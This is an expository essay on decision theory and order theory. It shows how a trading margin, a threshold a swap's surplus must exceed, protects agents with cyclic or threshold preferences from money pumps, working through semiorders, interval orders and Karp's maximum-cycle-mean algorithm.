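# Trading margins as protection against money pumps: which preference cycles a threshold stops, and what it costs

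## Money pumps, small differences and the idea of a trading margin

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that leaves the agent with what it had at the start but less money. Philosophers and economists use the idea mainly to argue about circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. One simple defence is a trading margin, which means the agent trades only when the improvement exceeds the price by more than a fixed amount. People do something similar when they ignore differences too small to notice.

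Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the pump with a university hiring example adapted from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers B to C and A to B because the preferred post in each pair carries more prestige for slightly less money.

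The dean lets her exchange A for C if she slips him $20. He then lets her exchange C for B for another $20, and B for A for another $20. She now holds her first contract again and has lost $60. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can offer her contract C again and repeat the cycle. After 84 rounds, she has paid him $5,040, which is more than the $5,000 salary.

This candidate treats each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. If she knew the dean's whole schedule in advance, she could reason backwards from the end. She would take the third trade if it came, so accepting the second means finishing with contract A and $60 less. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to A. Gustafsson then reorders the offers so that she loses money even with this foresight. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave her with A and make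 no more offers. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. She would take C at the last offer, so at the second she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first she is therefore choosing between B and A minus the payment. Since she prefers A to B by more than the payment, she pays to keep the contract she already held.

Gustafsson aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone ever meets such a dean. A trading margin is meant to solve a more practical problem by keeping the preference cycle from costing money, while leaving the cycle itself in place.

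### Differences too small to notice

The best-known example of preferences with a threshold comes from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, and is quoted by Suzuki (2010) in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. A drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He is given 401 cups, the first with one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, so that the last contains five. He will be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first, so his indifference is intransitive. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, retell the story with single grains of sugar. A drinker cannot tell a cup with n grains from one with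 n + 1, whatever n is, yet most people care how sweet their coffee is.

Psychologists had been measuring the limits of the senses since Ernst Heinrich Weber's work of 1834. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person detects with some set probability, which Argenziano and Gilboa give as typically 75% in experiments. Under Weber's law, this difference is proportional to the stimulus, so someone holding a weight x₀ notices an addition only when it reaches k·x₀, where k is a constant. If k were 0.02, a person holding 100 grams would notice an extra 2 grams, and a person holding a kilogram would need 20. *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha* (Aggio, 2025), a history of these ideas in economics, distinguishes Weber's law, which concerns only physical quantities, from Gustav Fechner's law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.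 On a logarithmic scale a proportional threshold becomes a fixed one, because x₁ ≥ (1 + k)x₀ is the same condition as ln x₁ − ln x₀ ≥ ln(1 + k), whose right-hand side doesn't depend on x₀. So a threshold can be fixed on a scale of value and still grow in grams. A margin fixed in dollars is cruder, because five dollars is more than most cups of coffee are worth but negligible to someone buying a house.

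Wallace Armstrong, who had studied psychology and taught anthropology at Cambridge before he turned to the theory of choice in 1939, pressed the point on his fellow economists. If a person substitutes bread for cheese a little at a time, he may be indifferent at every step and still arrive at a combination that he clearly likes more, or less, than the first. Armstrong was criticizing the theory of John Hicks and Roy Allen, which sorted options into sets and assumed that a person is indifferent between any two options in the same set. Aggio finds forerunners in Edgeworth (1881), Pareto (1909) and Georgescu-Roegen (1936). Aggio also argues that Armstrong made a mistake, or at least took a liberty, when he used a statistical notion, a difference that people detect some of the time, as a sharp threshold.

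Luce formalised the sharp threshold by axiomatising semiorders, a class of preferences with intransitive indifference. He showed that semiorders amount to a theory of utility with just-noticeable differences, and he let the threshold vary with the level of utility. Suzuki uses a simpler form, as do Argenziano and Gilboa, in which the threshold is a constant δ and a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

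### The acceptance rule

Money pumps involve prices, so the threshold has to apply to value and price together. Let the swap value w(x→y) be the most the agent would pay to exchange x for y when it looks at that exchange alone and applies no margin. The dean's story shows only that each of the candidate's three swap values is at least $20. Suppose they are these:

| Trade | Swap value | Surplus at a price of $20 |
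|---|---|---|
| A → C | $50 | $30 |
| C → B | $30 | $10 |
| B → A | $40 | $20 |

A preference cycle is a closed chain of options in which the agent prefers each option to the one before it, so every swap value in the chain is positive. The weakest leg is the smallest swap value, here the $30 for moving from C to B. The cycle average is the sum of the swap values divided by the number of trades, here $120 divided by three, or $40. If the dean had known these figures, he could have charged almost $120 a lap, twice what he took.

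The trading margin, m, is the amount by which a swap's value must exceed its price before the agent accepts. The rule is:

**Accept y in exchange for x at price p only if w(x→y) − p > m.**

With a margin of $5, the candidate still makes all three trades, because even the weakest leg leaves her a surplus of $10. With a margin of $10, she accepts C but refuses to trade it for B, so the pump stops after the dean has gained $20 and she holds a contract she prefers to her first. But if the dean lowers his price for B from $20 to $15, her surplus rises to $15, she accepts, and a full cycle costs her $55. With a margin of $30, she would refuse B even for free. The dean might then pay her to take it and recover the money on the other legs, so the margin she needs depends on the offers he can make as well as on the weakest leg and the cycle average.

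An agent whose swap values all come from one utility function has no such circle to exploit. For that agent w(x→y) = u(y) − u(x), and round the dean's three contracts the differences cancel:

[u(C) − u(A)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(A) − u(B)] = 0

The three terms cannot all be positive. Few agents are likely to be this exact, so a weaker description is more useful. An agent is nearly coherent if its swap values all lie within a small error ε of the differences given by a single utility function, so that |w(x→y) − (u(y) − u(x))| ≤ ε for every pair. The candidate does not fit this description, because for any utility function the errors on the three legs must add up to $120, so at least one of them is $40 or more.

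A shopper, by contrast, might like three mugs equally well but value each a few cents differently every time she looks. She might pay 20 cents to exchange the first for the second, 10 cents to exchange the second for the third, and 15 cents to exchange the third for the first. Her preferences form a three-step cycle like the candidate's, so nobody could distinguish the two women from a list of which options each prefers to which. With a margin of 25 cents, the shopper would refuse all three swaps, while the candidate's choices would hardly change.

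A money-pump argument needs a premise that connects preferring with paying. Gustafsson's premise is that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it "with some margin", so they would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to have X. (His margin is the positive swap value w, not m.) He needs the premise to rule out agents that escape the pump simply by preferring never to pay for anything. The acceptance rule offers a different escape, because it protects the agent only through the swaps the agent would not make even for free. If the agent would make a swap for free, then w is greater than m, and the agent will also make the swap at any price below w − m. Turning down a free improvement certainly loses the agent something, and one can object that it is also a defect in itself. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much the agent would otherwise lose to the cycles.

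It also matters that the agent keeps what it has when the surplus is too small. If Luce's drinker accepted each neighbouring cup he was offered, he could go from one cube to five without ever making a trade he minded.

Ignoring small differences can even create a cycle. Gustafsson's coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When he tastes no difference, he prefers less sugar, to keep his intake down. He can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better. So he prefers one to two, two to three, and three to one. The dean's candidate has cyclic preferences for much the same reason. She lets rank outweigh each of two $500 gaps in salary, but not the $1,000 gap they add up to. In both cases the threshold applies to a single attribute, taste or salary, and a second attribute decides whenever the difference in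 the first is small.

A trading margin applies to the value of the whole swap, including the second attribute. Suppose the drinker would pay 30 cents to move from one lump to three and a cent for each step back down. With a margin of 2 cents, he will buy the sweeter cup and keep it. A claim that an agent "ignores small differences" therefore has to specify which differences.

### Three reasons for having a margin

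An agent may have a margin because it cannot perceive the difference between two options, because it distrusts its own estimate of the difference, or because trading has a real cost. The same rule can serve in all three cases, so an observer could not identify the reason from the agent's refusals alone. However, how much the agent loses by refusing depends on the reason. For instance, an agent with a $4 margin would decline to pay $5 for a swap worth $8, because the $3 surplus is smaller than its margin.

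If the margin exists because the agent can't perceive small differences, nobody chose it, and the $8 figure cannot have come from direct comparison. It must have come from something like a label, or from the indirect kind of comparison that Gustafsson describes, in which one lump of sugar tastes different from three but two lumps do not, so one can be told from two. Whether the agent has lost anything by refusing to trade then depends on whether unfelt differences matter. On Aggio's account, Armstrong argued in 1951 that they do, because a person could be indifferent between two options that bring different levels of welfare if the levels were too close for the person to tell apart. Small unfelt amounts can add up. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine many people each giving one cent to the same man, who becomes rich although none of them notices the missing cent.

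Distrust is a different condition, though the two are easily confused. Horan notes in *Threshold Luce Rules* that Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination: the thresholds of 1956, and a 1959 theory that laid the foundation for models of discrete choice, in which a person picks the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. An agent with a noisy estimate does register a difference. It values the swap at $8 but knows that the true figure could as well be $2 or $14. If its errors fall evenly on both sides, and nobody has picked out the offer because the agent was likely to overvalue it, then refusing costs the agent $3 on average. Better information would let the agent reduce this loss by lowering the margin. The $3 figure depends on both conditions, and the second fails if a dean chooses his offers with the agent's mistakes in mind.

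If the fee and paperwork come to $4, however, the swap would leave the agent $1 worse off, so declining it is correct. Only the part of a margin that exceeds the real cost of trading can make the agent worse off.

So anyone who proposes a trading margin has to establish which preference cycles it stops, which ones an exploiter can still profit from by choosing his offers and prices, and how much the agent loses by refusing good trades.

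## Order theory: preferences that ignore small differences

The simplest agent to protect is one that values all swaps with a single utility function. For a free swap, its acceptance rule reduces to u(y) − u(x) > m. This is a semiorder with a constant threshold, and mathematicians know exactly which chains of preference and indifference such a relation can contain. *Upper Semicontinuous Representations of Semiorders as Interval Orders* (Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon, 2026) traces the idea past Luce to Norbert Wiener's 1914 work on measurement.

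### The axioms and the utility function behind them

Write aPb when the agent prefers a to b, and aIb when it prefers neither and so is indifferent. Luce used four axioms and treated P and I as two separate relations. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified them to three axioms about P alone. For all options a, b, c and d:

- S1: not aPa. The agent never prefers an option to itself.
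- S2: if aPb and cPd, then aPd or cPb. Given two preferences, the agent also prefers the better option of one pair to the worse option of the other, in at least one of the two possible ways.
- S3: if aPb and bPc, then aPd or dPc. When the agent prefers a to b and b to c, no fourth option can tie with both a and c.

A fixed threshold produces both S2 and S3. For S2, if d is no better than b, then a exceeds d by more than the threshold, because it already exceeds b by that much. If d is better than b, then c exceeds b by more than the threshold, because it already exceeds d by that much. For S3, two noticeable steps add up to more than two thresholds, so any fourth option is more than one threshold away from at least one end.

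Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. If a relation satisfies S1 to S3, there is a utility function u such that

**aPb exactly when u(a) > u(b) + 1.**

The 1 is only a choice of unit. If the agent's margin is $5, one unit of utility is worth $5.

Suppose three options, Low, Middle and High, have utilities 0, 0.9 and 1.8. The agent prefers High to Low because the gap between them is 1.8, which is more than the threshold of 1. It is indifferent between Low and Middle and between Middle and High because each of those gaps is only 0.9.

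In their proof, Scott and Suppes start with the agent's preferences and derive the numbers. They first rank tied options by comparing each with third options. The agent prefers High to Low but not to Middle, so Middle must be better than Low. It prefers High to Low but doesn't prefer Middle to Low, so High must be better than Middle. Scott and Suppes then assign numbers from the lowest option up. Each option's number must be more than 1 above that of every option the agent likes noticeably less, and no more than 1 above that of any option tied with it. Low gets 0 and Middle gets 1/2. High must then be above 1 but no higher than 3/2, and their formula gives 4/3.

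These numbers differ from 0, 0.9 and 1.8 but give the same three comparisons, so with three options the utility function is far from unique. Gilboa and Lapson (1995), however, in *Aggregation of Semiorders*, describe the utility function behind a semiorder as almost unique, so that differences in utility are meaningful as well as the ranking. That is more plausible for a case like Luce's 401 cups of coffee, where one can measure the distance between two cups by counting the just-noticeable steps between them.

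The restriction to finite sets matters. Suppose an agent noticeably preferred each option in an endless list to the one before it, and preferred one further option to everything on the list. Each step would add more than 1 to the utility, so the further option would need infinite utility. But an exploiter with a limited stock of goods can't present such a list.

Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive. If aPb and bPc, then u(a) > u(b) + 1 > u(c) + 2, so aPc. It also has no cycles, since a cycle of n strict preferences would require u(a) > u(a) + n. Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, derives transitivity from the axioms without using utilities. Replacing d with a in S3 gives the conclusion "aPa or aPc", and S1 rules out aPa. But indifference is not transitive, as Low, Middle and High show.

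So a threshold on overall value never creates a cycle of strict preferences, though a threshold on taste alone created one for Gustafsson's coffee drinker.

### What the agent does when it is indifferent

An agent with no strict preference cycles can still be money-pumped if it accepts swaps to which it is indifferent.

Suppose it accepts. It starts with High, and an exploiter offers it Middle for free. The loss of 0.9 is below the threshold, so it agrees. For the same reason, it then agrees to swap Middle for Low for free. Now the exploiter offers High at a price of 0.7, counting money in the same units as utility. Even after paying, the agent would be 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 better off, which is more than the threshold, so it pays and ends up with its original option and 0.7 less money. The exploiter could charge any price below 0.8 and repeat the cycle.

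A longer series of small steps costs this agent more. If it starts with an option worth 9, ten free swaps that each lose it 0.9 take it down to 0, and it will then pay almost 8 to get the original option back. The threshold makes this pump possible for an agent that accepts swaps when indifferent.

Suppose that the agent keeps what it has when it is indifferent. If it holds High, it refuses both Middle and Low, so the exploiter never gets to make the offer that would earn him money. If it holds Low, it refuses Middle, pays up to 0.8 for High, and then stays there. In general, the agent trades x for y at price p only when u(y) − u(x) > 1 + p. After n trades, it has therefore paid less than its total gain in utility minus n. If it is back at its starting option, its total gain is zero, so it can't have made any trades.

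The agent's protection therefore comes from the semiorder together with the rule of refusal. The argument applies only when prices are never negative, so it doesn't cover an exploiter who pays small bonuses to get an indifferent agent to trade. The drawback of refusing is that an agent holding Middle will turn down High even for free.

An agent that accepted indifferent swaps would need a stronger condition, which economists call Suzumura consistency. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) contrasts this condition, which Suzumura introduced in 1976, with ordinary acyclicity. Acyclicity excludes closed chains made up entirely of strict preferences, while Suzumura consistency excludes any closed chain of preferences and indifferences that contains even one strict preference. The chain from Low to High to Middle and back to Low contains exactly one strict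 preference, so the example is acyclic but not Suzumura consistent.

Suzumura also proved that a relation is consistent exactly when some complete ranking extends it and keeps all its strict preferences. In a semiorder every pair is already either strict or tied, so an extension has no comparisons left to add, and the semiorder is consistent only if it is itself a complete ranking. An agent that accepts indifferent swaps is therefore safe only if its indifference is transitive, but intransitive indifference is what distinguishes a semiorder from an ordinary ranking.

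### Counting strict and indifferent steps

Dziewulski proves a result that further narrows which closed chains a semiorder allows. It concerns chains of weak preference, where at each step the agent either strictly prefers the next option or is indifferent between the two. If the strict steps outnumber the indifferent ones, the agent strictly prefers the last option to the first. If the numbers are equal, the last option has higher utility than the first, though perhaps not noticeably higher.

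With the utility function in hand, the reason is simple arithmetic. Let s be the number of strict steps and t the number of indifferent steps. Each strict step raises utility by more than 1, and each indifferent step lowers it by at most 1. So whenever there is at least one strict step,

u(last) − u(first) > s − t.

If s is greater than t, then s − t is at least 1 and the total gain is noticeable. If s equals t, the gain is only known to be positive.

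Dziewulski's own proof uses the axioms instead. Whenever two strict steps and one indifferent step are consecutive, in any order, the axioms imply a strict preference between the two ends. A single strict step can therefore replace all three, which removes one strict and one indifferent step. Repeating this leaves only strict steps, and the result then follows from the transitivity of strict preference.

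In a closed chain the last option is also the first, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and s must be less than t. **Every closed chain in a semiorder therefore has fewer strict steps than indifferent ones.** In the example, going up from Low to High is one strict step, and coming back down through Middle takes two indifferent steps.

An exploiter has to follow a closed chain like this to make money from an agent that accepts trades when indifferent. If he charges only for improvements that remain noticeable after the price, he collects on fewer than half of his trades. The indifferent steps lower the agent's utility by at most t in total, so the strict steps raise it by at most t. The agent keeps a surplus of more than 1 on each of the s strict steps, so the exploiter's profit per lap is less than t − s. In the example, this limit is 2 − 1 = 1, but his profit can approach only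 0.8.

Conversely, if no closed chain breaks the counting rule, the relation is a semiorder. Isaak's proof of the Scott–Suppes theorem, in *Interval order representation via shortest paths*, shows why. Each strict preference gives an inequality saying that one utility is more than 1 above another, and each tie gives an inequality saying that it is at most 1 above. If some utilities satisfy all of these inequalities, the relation is a semiorder. Such utilities exist unless the inequalities around some closed chain add up to a contradiction, such as a number being less than itself. That happens exactly when the chain has at least as many strict steps as indifferent ones.

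Choi (2019), in *The Fractional Weak Discrepancy of (M, 2)-Free Posets*, expresses the same fact as a ratio. Each option gets a position on a scale, chosen so that every strict preference covers a distance of at least 1 and the largest distance between two tied options is as small as possible. That minimized distance equals the largest ratio of strict to indifferent steps in any closed chain. For a semiorder it always has the form r/(r + 1), such as 0, 1/2 or 2/3, and for any other transitive strict preference on a finite set it is at least 1. For example, placing Low, Middle and High at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 1/2, which matches the one strict and two indifferent steps.

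### Thresholds that differ between options

Real thresholds may differ between options. A buyer may know to the dollar what a familiar product is worth to him but have only a vague idea about an unfamiliar one. Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, studied preference relations with varying thresholds, called interval orders. Each option x has an interval of values from l(x) to r(x), and the agent prefers a to b exactly when a's whole interval lies above b's, so that l(a) > r(b). *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) treats the width of the interval as that option's threshold. If every interval has the same width, the relation is a semiorder.

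An interval order satisfies S1 and S2 but may violate S3. Strict preference is still transitive, because if l(a) > r(b) and l(b) > r(c), then l(a) > r(c). There are still no strict cycles, because every strict step raises the lower end of the interval. An agent that refuses trades when indifferent is therefore as safe as before.

The counting result no longer holds. Suppose the agent knows Low, Middle and High so well that their intervals shrink to the single points 0, 0.9 and 1.8. It then prefers High to Middle and Middle to Low. A fourth option, Unfamiliar, could be worth anything from 0 to 1.8, so the agent is indifferent between it and each of the other three. An interval order allows this pattern, in which three options form a strict chain and a fourth is tied with all of them. Isaak lists it as one of the two patterns that a semiorder excludes.

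If this agent accepts indifferent swaps, an exploiter can move it from High to Unfamiliar to Low for free, then charge it almost 0.9 for each step back up, first to Middle and then to High. This closed chain has two strict steps and two indifferent ones. If Unfamiliar's interval contained nine familiar options instead of three, the chain would have eight strict steps and still two indifferent ones.

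Unequal intervals also undermine the indirect comparisons that Scott and Suppes use to rank tied options. The agent prefers Middle to Low but does not prefer Unfamiliar to Low, which suggests that Middle is better than Unfamiliar. Yet it prefers High to Middle but not to Unfamiliar, which suggests the opposite. Bosi and colleagues cite a theorem that an interval order is a semiorder exactly when indirect comparisons never conflict in this way. These comparisons could therefore break ties consistently for any agent with a semiorder, but not for every agent with an interval order.

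### Differences noticed only some of the time

Semiorders and interval orders both sharply divide the differences an agent notices from those it misses. This is unrealistic if people detect the same small difference on some occasions and not on others, as they do in the experiments behind the just-noticeable difference. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single threshold with two, t₁ and t₂. The agent never prefers y to x if u(y) − u(x) is below t₁, always does if the difference is above t₂, and may or may not if it is in between.

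If Low, Middle and High have their original utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1.8, and t₁ is 0.8 and t₂ is 2, all three differences fall in the uncertain range. The agent could prefer High to Middle and Middle to Low but fail to notice the larger difference between High and Low, so its strict preferences would not be transitive. This cannot happen if t₂ is less than twice t₁, because two noticed steps add up to at least 2t₁, which is more than t₂, so the agent must also notice the combined difference.

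Strict cycles remain impossible whatever the two thresholds are, as long as t₁ is positive. Every strict preference raises utility by at least t₁, so a series of them can never return to its start. For a refusing agent, this holds even if it notices a given difference on one occasion and misses it on another, because its only mistakes are missed improvements and it never mistakes a loss for a gain. An agent whose errors sometimes reverse the ranking would not have this protection.

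A weaker form of the counting result still holds. In a closed chain, the s strict steps add at least s·t₁ and the t indifferent steps subtract at most t·t₂, so the ratio of strict to indifferent steps cannot exceed t₂/t₁. In the example, High over Middle, Middle over Low and a tie between Low and High make a chain with a ratio of 2, within the limit of 2/0.8 = 2.5. Hamburger and colleagues show that, unless the preferences form a semiorder, the smallest t₂/t₁ that fits them equals the highest ratio of strict to indifferent steps in any of their closed chains, and give a fast algorithm for finding it.

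They propose using this ratio to measure how far a set of preferences departs from one governed by utility alone. The interval order with nine familiar options and one unfamiliar one has a ratio of 4, even though it is transitive. A utility function with one sharp threshold would fit it badly, because the agent would have to miss a difference four times as large as the smallest one it notices.

The model also fits any set of preferences over n options that has no strict cycle, with t₁ = 1 and t₂ = n − 1. Finding thresholds that fit an agent's preferences therefore shows only that those preferences contain no strict cycle. Showing anything more requires a small ratio of t₂ to t₁.

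### An agent that was coherent already

Order theory thus gives a firm guarantee to an agent with a semiorder and a rule of refusal, but the guarantee depends on the agent having a utility function. The semiorder axioms do not mention one, but for a finite set they are enough to construct it, so a semiorder describes an agent that is coherent apart from its threshold. Dziewulski even treats the utility function as the agent's true preferences, the ones it would show if it could discriminate perfectly.

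Such an agent did not need a margin to be safe from money pumps. If it held High and had no threshold, it would notice that Middle and Low were worse and refuse both. The theorems show that adding a threshold to a coherent agent creates no money pump, provided the agent refuses when indifferent, but they don't show that a threshold can repair circular preferences.

The dean's candidate has preferences of that kind. With a margin of $30, equal to her weakest leg, she still prefers contract C to A and A to B, but she no longer prefers B to C. If she is also unwilling to move from B to C, her preferences form a closed chain with two strict steps and one indifferent step, which no semiorder allows. But she has no strict cycle left, and she will not complete the circuit even if the dean charges her nothing. A margin can evidently stop some cycles in agents with no exact underlying utility, but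 the margin needed depends on the swap values, which a record of strict and indifferent choices doesn't include.

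## Graph theory: which cycles a given margin stops

A graph can record the swap values that a record of strict and indifferent choices leaves out. Each option is a point, and each pair of options has an arrow in each direction, labelled with the value of that swap. Some values will be negative. For example, if the agent would give up a mug for a pen only if someone paid it $3, the arrow from mug to pen is labelled −3. Every arrow in a preference cycle is positive, but an exploiter may also gain by leading the agent along a negative arrow, so "cycle" below means any closed chain of arrows.

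### The profit from one round of trades

Under the acceptance rule, an exploiter has to keep the price of each swap below w(x→y) − m. Suppose he leads the agent round a cycle of n trades and sets each price just under its limit. The margin comes off the price n times, so he collects just under

**(sum of the swap values) − n × m.**

His profit per trade is therefore just under the cycle average minus the margin m. If the average is above m, even slightly, he can make money and repeat the cycle. If it equals m, he makes a small loss, because every price must be slightly below its limit.

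This derivation assumes that the agent values money separately from the goods, so losing $10 matters equally to it whatever it holds and however much it has already spent. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) cites a proof that a consumer's purchases allow no money pump exactly when a quasilinear utility function explains them. If the dean's candidate cared less about prestige as her savings ran out, the dean would earn less from each round than from the one before.

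The derivation also assumes that the swap values stay fixed. In the LessWrong forum post *Money pumping*, Armstrong (2009) distinguishes strong from weak money pumps. A strong pump returns both parties to exactly where they started, so the exploiter can begin again at once. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, but a lottery it held may have paid out in the meantime. The profit formula covers only strong pumps, because in a weak pump the exploiter trades both before and after the lottery is drawn, and the draw changes the options.

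### Exploiters who pay as well as charge

Suppose an agent would pay 6 to exchange X for Y, 5 to exchange Y for Z, and 1 to exchange Z for X. Subtracting the margin from each swap value gives the limit that the price must stay below:

| Trade | Swap value | Price limit if m = 2 | Price limit if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Y → Z | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Z → X | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Whole round | 12 | 6 | 0 |

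With a margin of 2, an exploiter who can only charge for trades never completes the cycle. The weakest leg, swapping Z for X, is worth only 1 to the agent, so the agent refuses it even for free and keeps Z.

An exploiter who can also pay does not have this difficulty. He charges just under 4 for Y and just under 3 for Z, pays the agent just over 1 to take X back, and keeps just under 6. The agent needs a margin of 4, the cycle average, to stop him.

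Armstrong describes a smaller version of this tactic, in which the exploiter adds a trinket to a trade that leaves the agent indifferent and gets the trinket back later. The tactic doesn't take much capital. An exploiter who finds the agent holding X collects almost 7 before paying out 1. Every profitable cycle has a starting point like X, from which the exploiter's running total never falls below zero.

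The dean could do the same to a candidate with a $30 margin. Her swap values were $50, $30 and $40, so he could charge her just under $20 for contract C, pay her a cent to take B, and charge just under $10 for A. That earns him almost $30 a round. She needs a margin of $40 to stop him.

When the exploiter can't pay, a margin of m keeps the agent safe if removing every arrow whose swap value is m or less leaves no cycles. The margin the agent needs is therefore the largest of the cycles' smallest swap values.

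A cycle's weakest leg is never greater than the cycle's average, so a margin that passes the cycle-average test also stops an exploiter who can only charge. But a margin that stops only that exploiter may still allow large losses to one who can also pay. If the swap values are 100, 100 and 1, a margin of 1 blocks the cycle for someone who can only charge, but someone who can also pay earns almost 198 a round. Relying on the lower margin would be unwise, because he has to pay only a few cents to get past the weak leg.

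### A utility function for every safe margin

An agent faces many cycles at once, and a margin that stops one may not stop another. There is a single condition that covers them all:

**A margin m stops every cycle exactly when some utility function u satisfies w(x→y) ≤ u(y) − u(x) + m for every pair of options.**

In other words, there has to be a utility function by whose standard the agent never overvalues a swap by more than its margin.

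Suppose there is a function u such that w(x→y) − m ≤ u(y) − u(x) for every trade x→y. The agent accepts a price p only if p < w(x→y) − m, so every trade it accepts raises its utility by more than it pays. The changes in utility around a cycle sum to zero, so the prices sum to less than zero and the exploiter loses money.

This also settles a case that the order-theory argument left open, in which the exploiter pays small bonuses to an agent with a single exact utility function. Such an agent satisfies the condition with any margin of zero or more, so the exploiter always pays more in bonuses than he can recover.

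For the other direction, suppose no cycle has an average above m, and give each arrow the length m − w(x→y), which is the price limit with its sign reversed. The total length of a cycle of n arrows is then n × m minus the sum of its swap values, and this total is never negative. Going round a cycle therefore can't shorten a route, so if the number of options is finite, each option has a shortest route ending at it. The route may start at any option, and staying at x counts as a route of length zero.

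Let d(x) be the length of the shortest route ending at x. One way to reach y is to follow that route to x and then take the arrow from x to y. The shortest route to y can't be longer than this, so

d(y) ≤ d(x) + m − w(x→y).

Setting u(x) = −d(x) and rearranging gives w(x→y) ≤ u(y) − u(x) + m, as required. Hamburger and colleagues use the same shortest-path method to find utilities for their two-threshold preferences.

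The utilities built this way have a simple meaning. Since each length is a price limit with its sign reversed, u(x) is the limit on what an exploiter could collect while bringing the agent to x from whichever starting point suits him best. With a margin of 4, the limits in the example are 2, 1 and −3. He can collect nothing by bringing the agent to X, up to 2 by bringing it to Y, and up to 2 + 1 = 3 by bringing it to Z. So u is 0 for X, 2 for Y and 3 for Z, and the three conditions are:

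- X → Y: 6 ≤ 2 − 0 + 4
- Y → Z: 5 ≤ 3 − 2 + 4
- Z → X: 1 ≤ 0 − 3 + 4

All three hold with nothing to spare. For any margin, the three conditions add up to 12 ≤ 3m, so no utility function could satisfy them with a margin below 4. (If the agent would have to receive 6, 5 and 1 to make the same exchanges in reverse, those arrows carry −6, −5 and −1 and satisfy the condition easily.)

This utility function ranks Z above X, although the agent would pay 1 to exchange Z for X. The other two swap values are much larger and favor Z, and with the margin they in effect determine the ranking. The margin also caps the total an exploiter can collect. The agent pays less than 3 in total for moving from X to Z, and after that no sequence of trades can extract more. With a margin below 4 there is no cap, because the exploiter can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

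For a nearly coherent agent, whose errors never exceed ε, this result guarantees that **a margin of ε stops cycles of every length**. Longer cycles don't need a larger margin, because the errors in a cycle of n trades add up to at most n × ε, and the margin also takes n × ε off the exploiter's prices. With errors of up to 10 cents and no margin, an agent could lose almost $10 in a cycle of 100 trades. A 10-cent margin prevents this, even if the errors change from one offer to the next, as long as none is larger than 10 cents.

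The condition limits only overvaluation, so an agent may be far from coherent and still be safe. Suppose someone is attached to whichever of two identical mugs she owns and wants $5 to exchange it for the other, so both arrows have weight −5. Every utility function misses at least one of these weights by $5 or more, yet she needs no margin because she never pays to trade. Someone who always wants the mug he doesn't have, and would pay $5 to switch, needs a margin of $5.

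If the agent would pay as much to make a swap as it would have to be paid to reverse it, so that w(y→x) = −w(x→y), then overvaluing a swap in one direction means undervaluing it in the other. The smallest safe margin then equals the smallest ε for which the agent is nearly coherent.

Armstrong claims that people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the axioms of expected utility. For strong pumps, the smallest safe margin measures that extent. It is the largest overvaluation that remains under the utility function chosen to minimize it. Lanier and colleagues prove a similar equality for a consumer's purchases. The most an arbitrageur could extract over the whole record equals the least utility the consumer could have wasted under any quasilinear utility function. Their figure is a total over many purchases, whereas the margin depends on the average error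 per trade in the worst cycle.

### Calculating the margin an agent needs

The smallest safe margin is the largest cycle average in the graph, or zero if no average is positive. Checking every cycle soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Ten options form 1,112,073 cycles, counting each cycle once regardless of its starting point.

Karp (1978) found a much faster method. He stated it for the smallest cycle average, but reversing the sign of every number lets it find the largest. Dasdan and Gupta describe his algorithm as one of the fastest and most common for both problems. The numbers on the arrows can be positive or negative (Righini, *The minimum mean cycle problem*), so the method also handles unattractive swaps.

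Pick any starting option. For each option v and each number of trades k, let G(k, v) be the largest total swap value of any series of exactly k trades that leads from the start to v. The series may visit an option more than once. Each total comes from the previous ones, because the last trade must have come from some option x:

G(k, v) = the largest value of G(k − 1, x) + w(x→v) over all x.

With n options, continue until k = n. In the example, starting from X and including the reverse arrows of −6, −5 and −1, the totals are:

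| Number of trades | Ending at X | Ending at Y | Ending at Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | none | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | −1 |

The next step is to compare the last entry in each column with each earlier entry and divide the difference by the number of extra trades. For X, the total rises from 0 to 12 over three trades, or 4 per trade, and also from 0 to 12 over the final trade alone, or 12 per trade. Karp's formula uses the smallest figure in each column, so X gets 4. Y gets 0, the smaller of 0 and 12, and Z gets −12, the smaller of 0 and −12. The largest of these three results, 4, is the largest cycle average.

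Karp's proof subtracts the same amount c from every arrow, as a margin does from an exploiter's prices. This lowers every cycle average and every figure in the formula by c, so it is enough to prove the formula when the largest cycle average is zero. Then going round a cycle never increases a total. The best total for each option can therefore be reached in fewer than n trades, and a series of n trades can't give a higher total. So the smallest figure in each column is at most zero.

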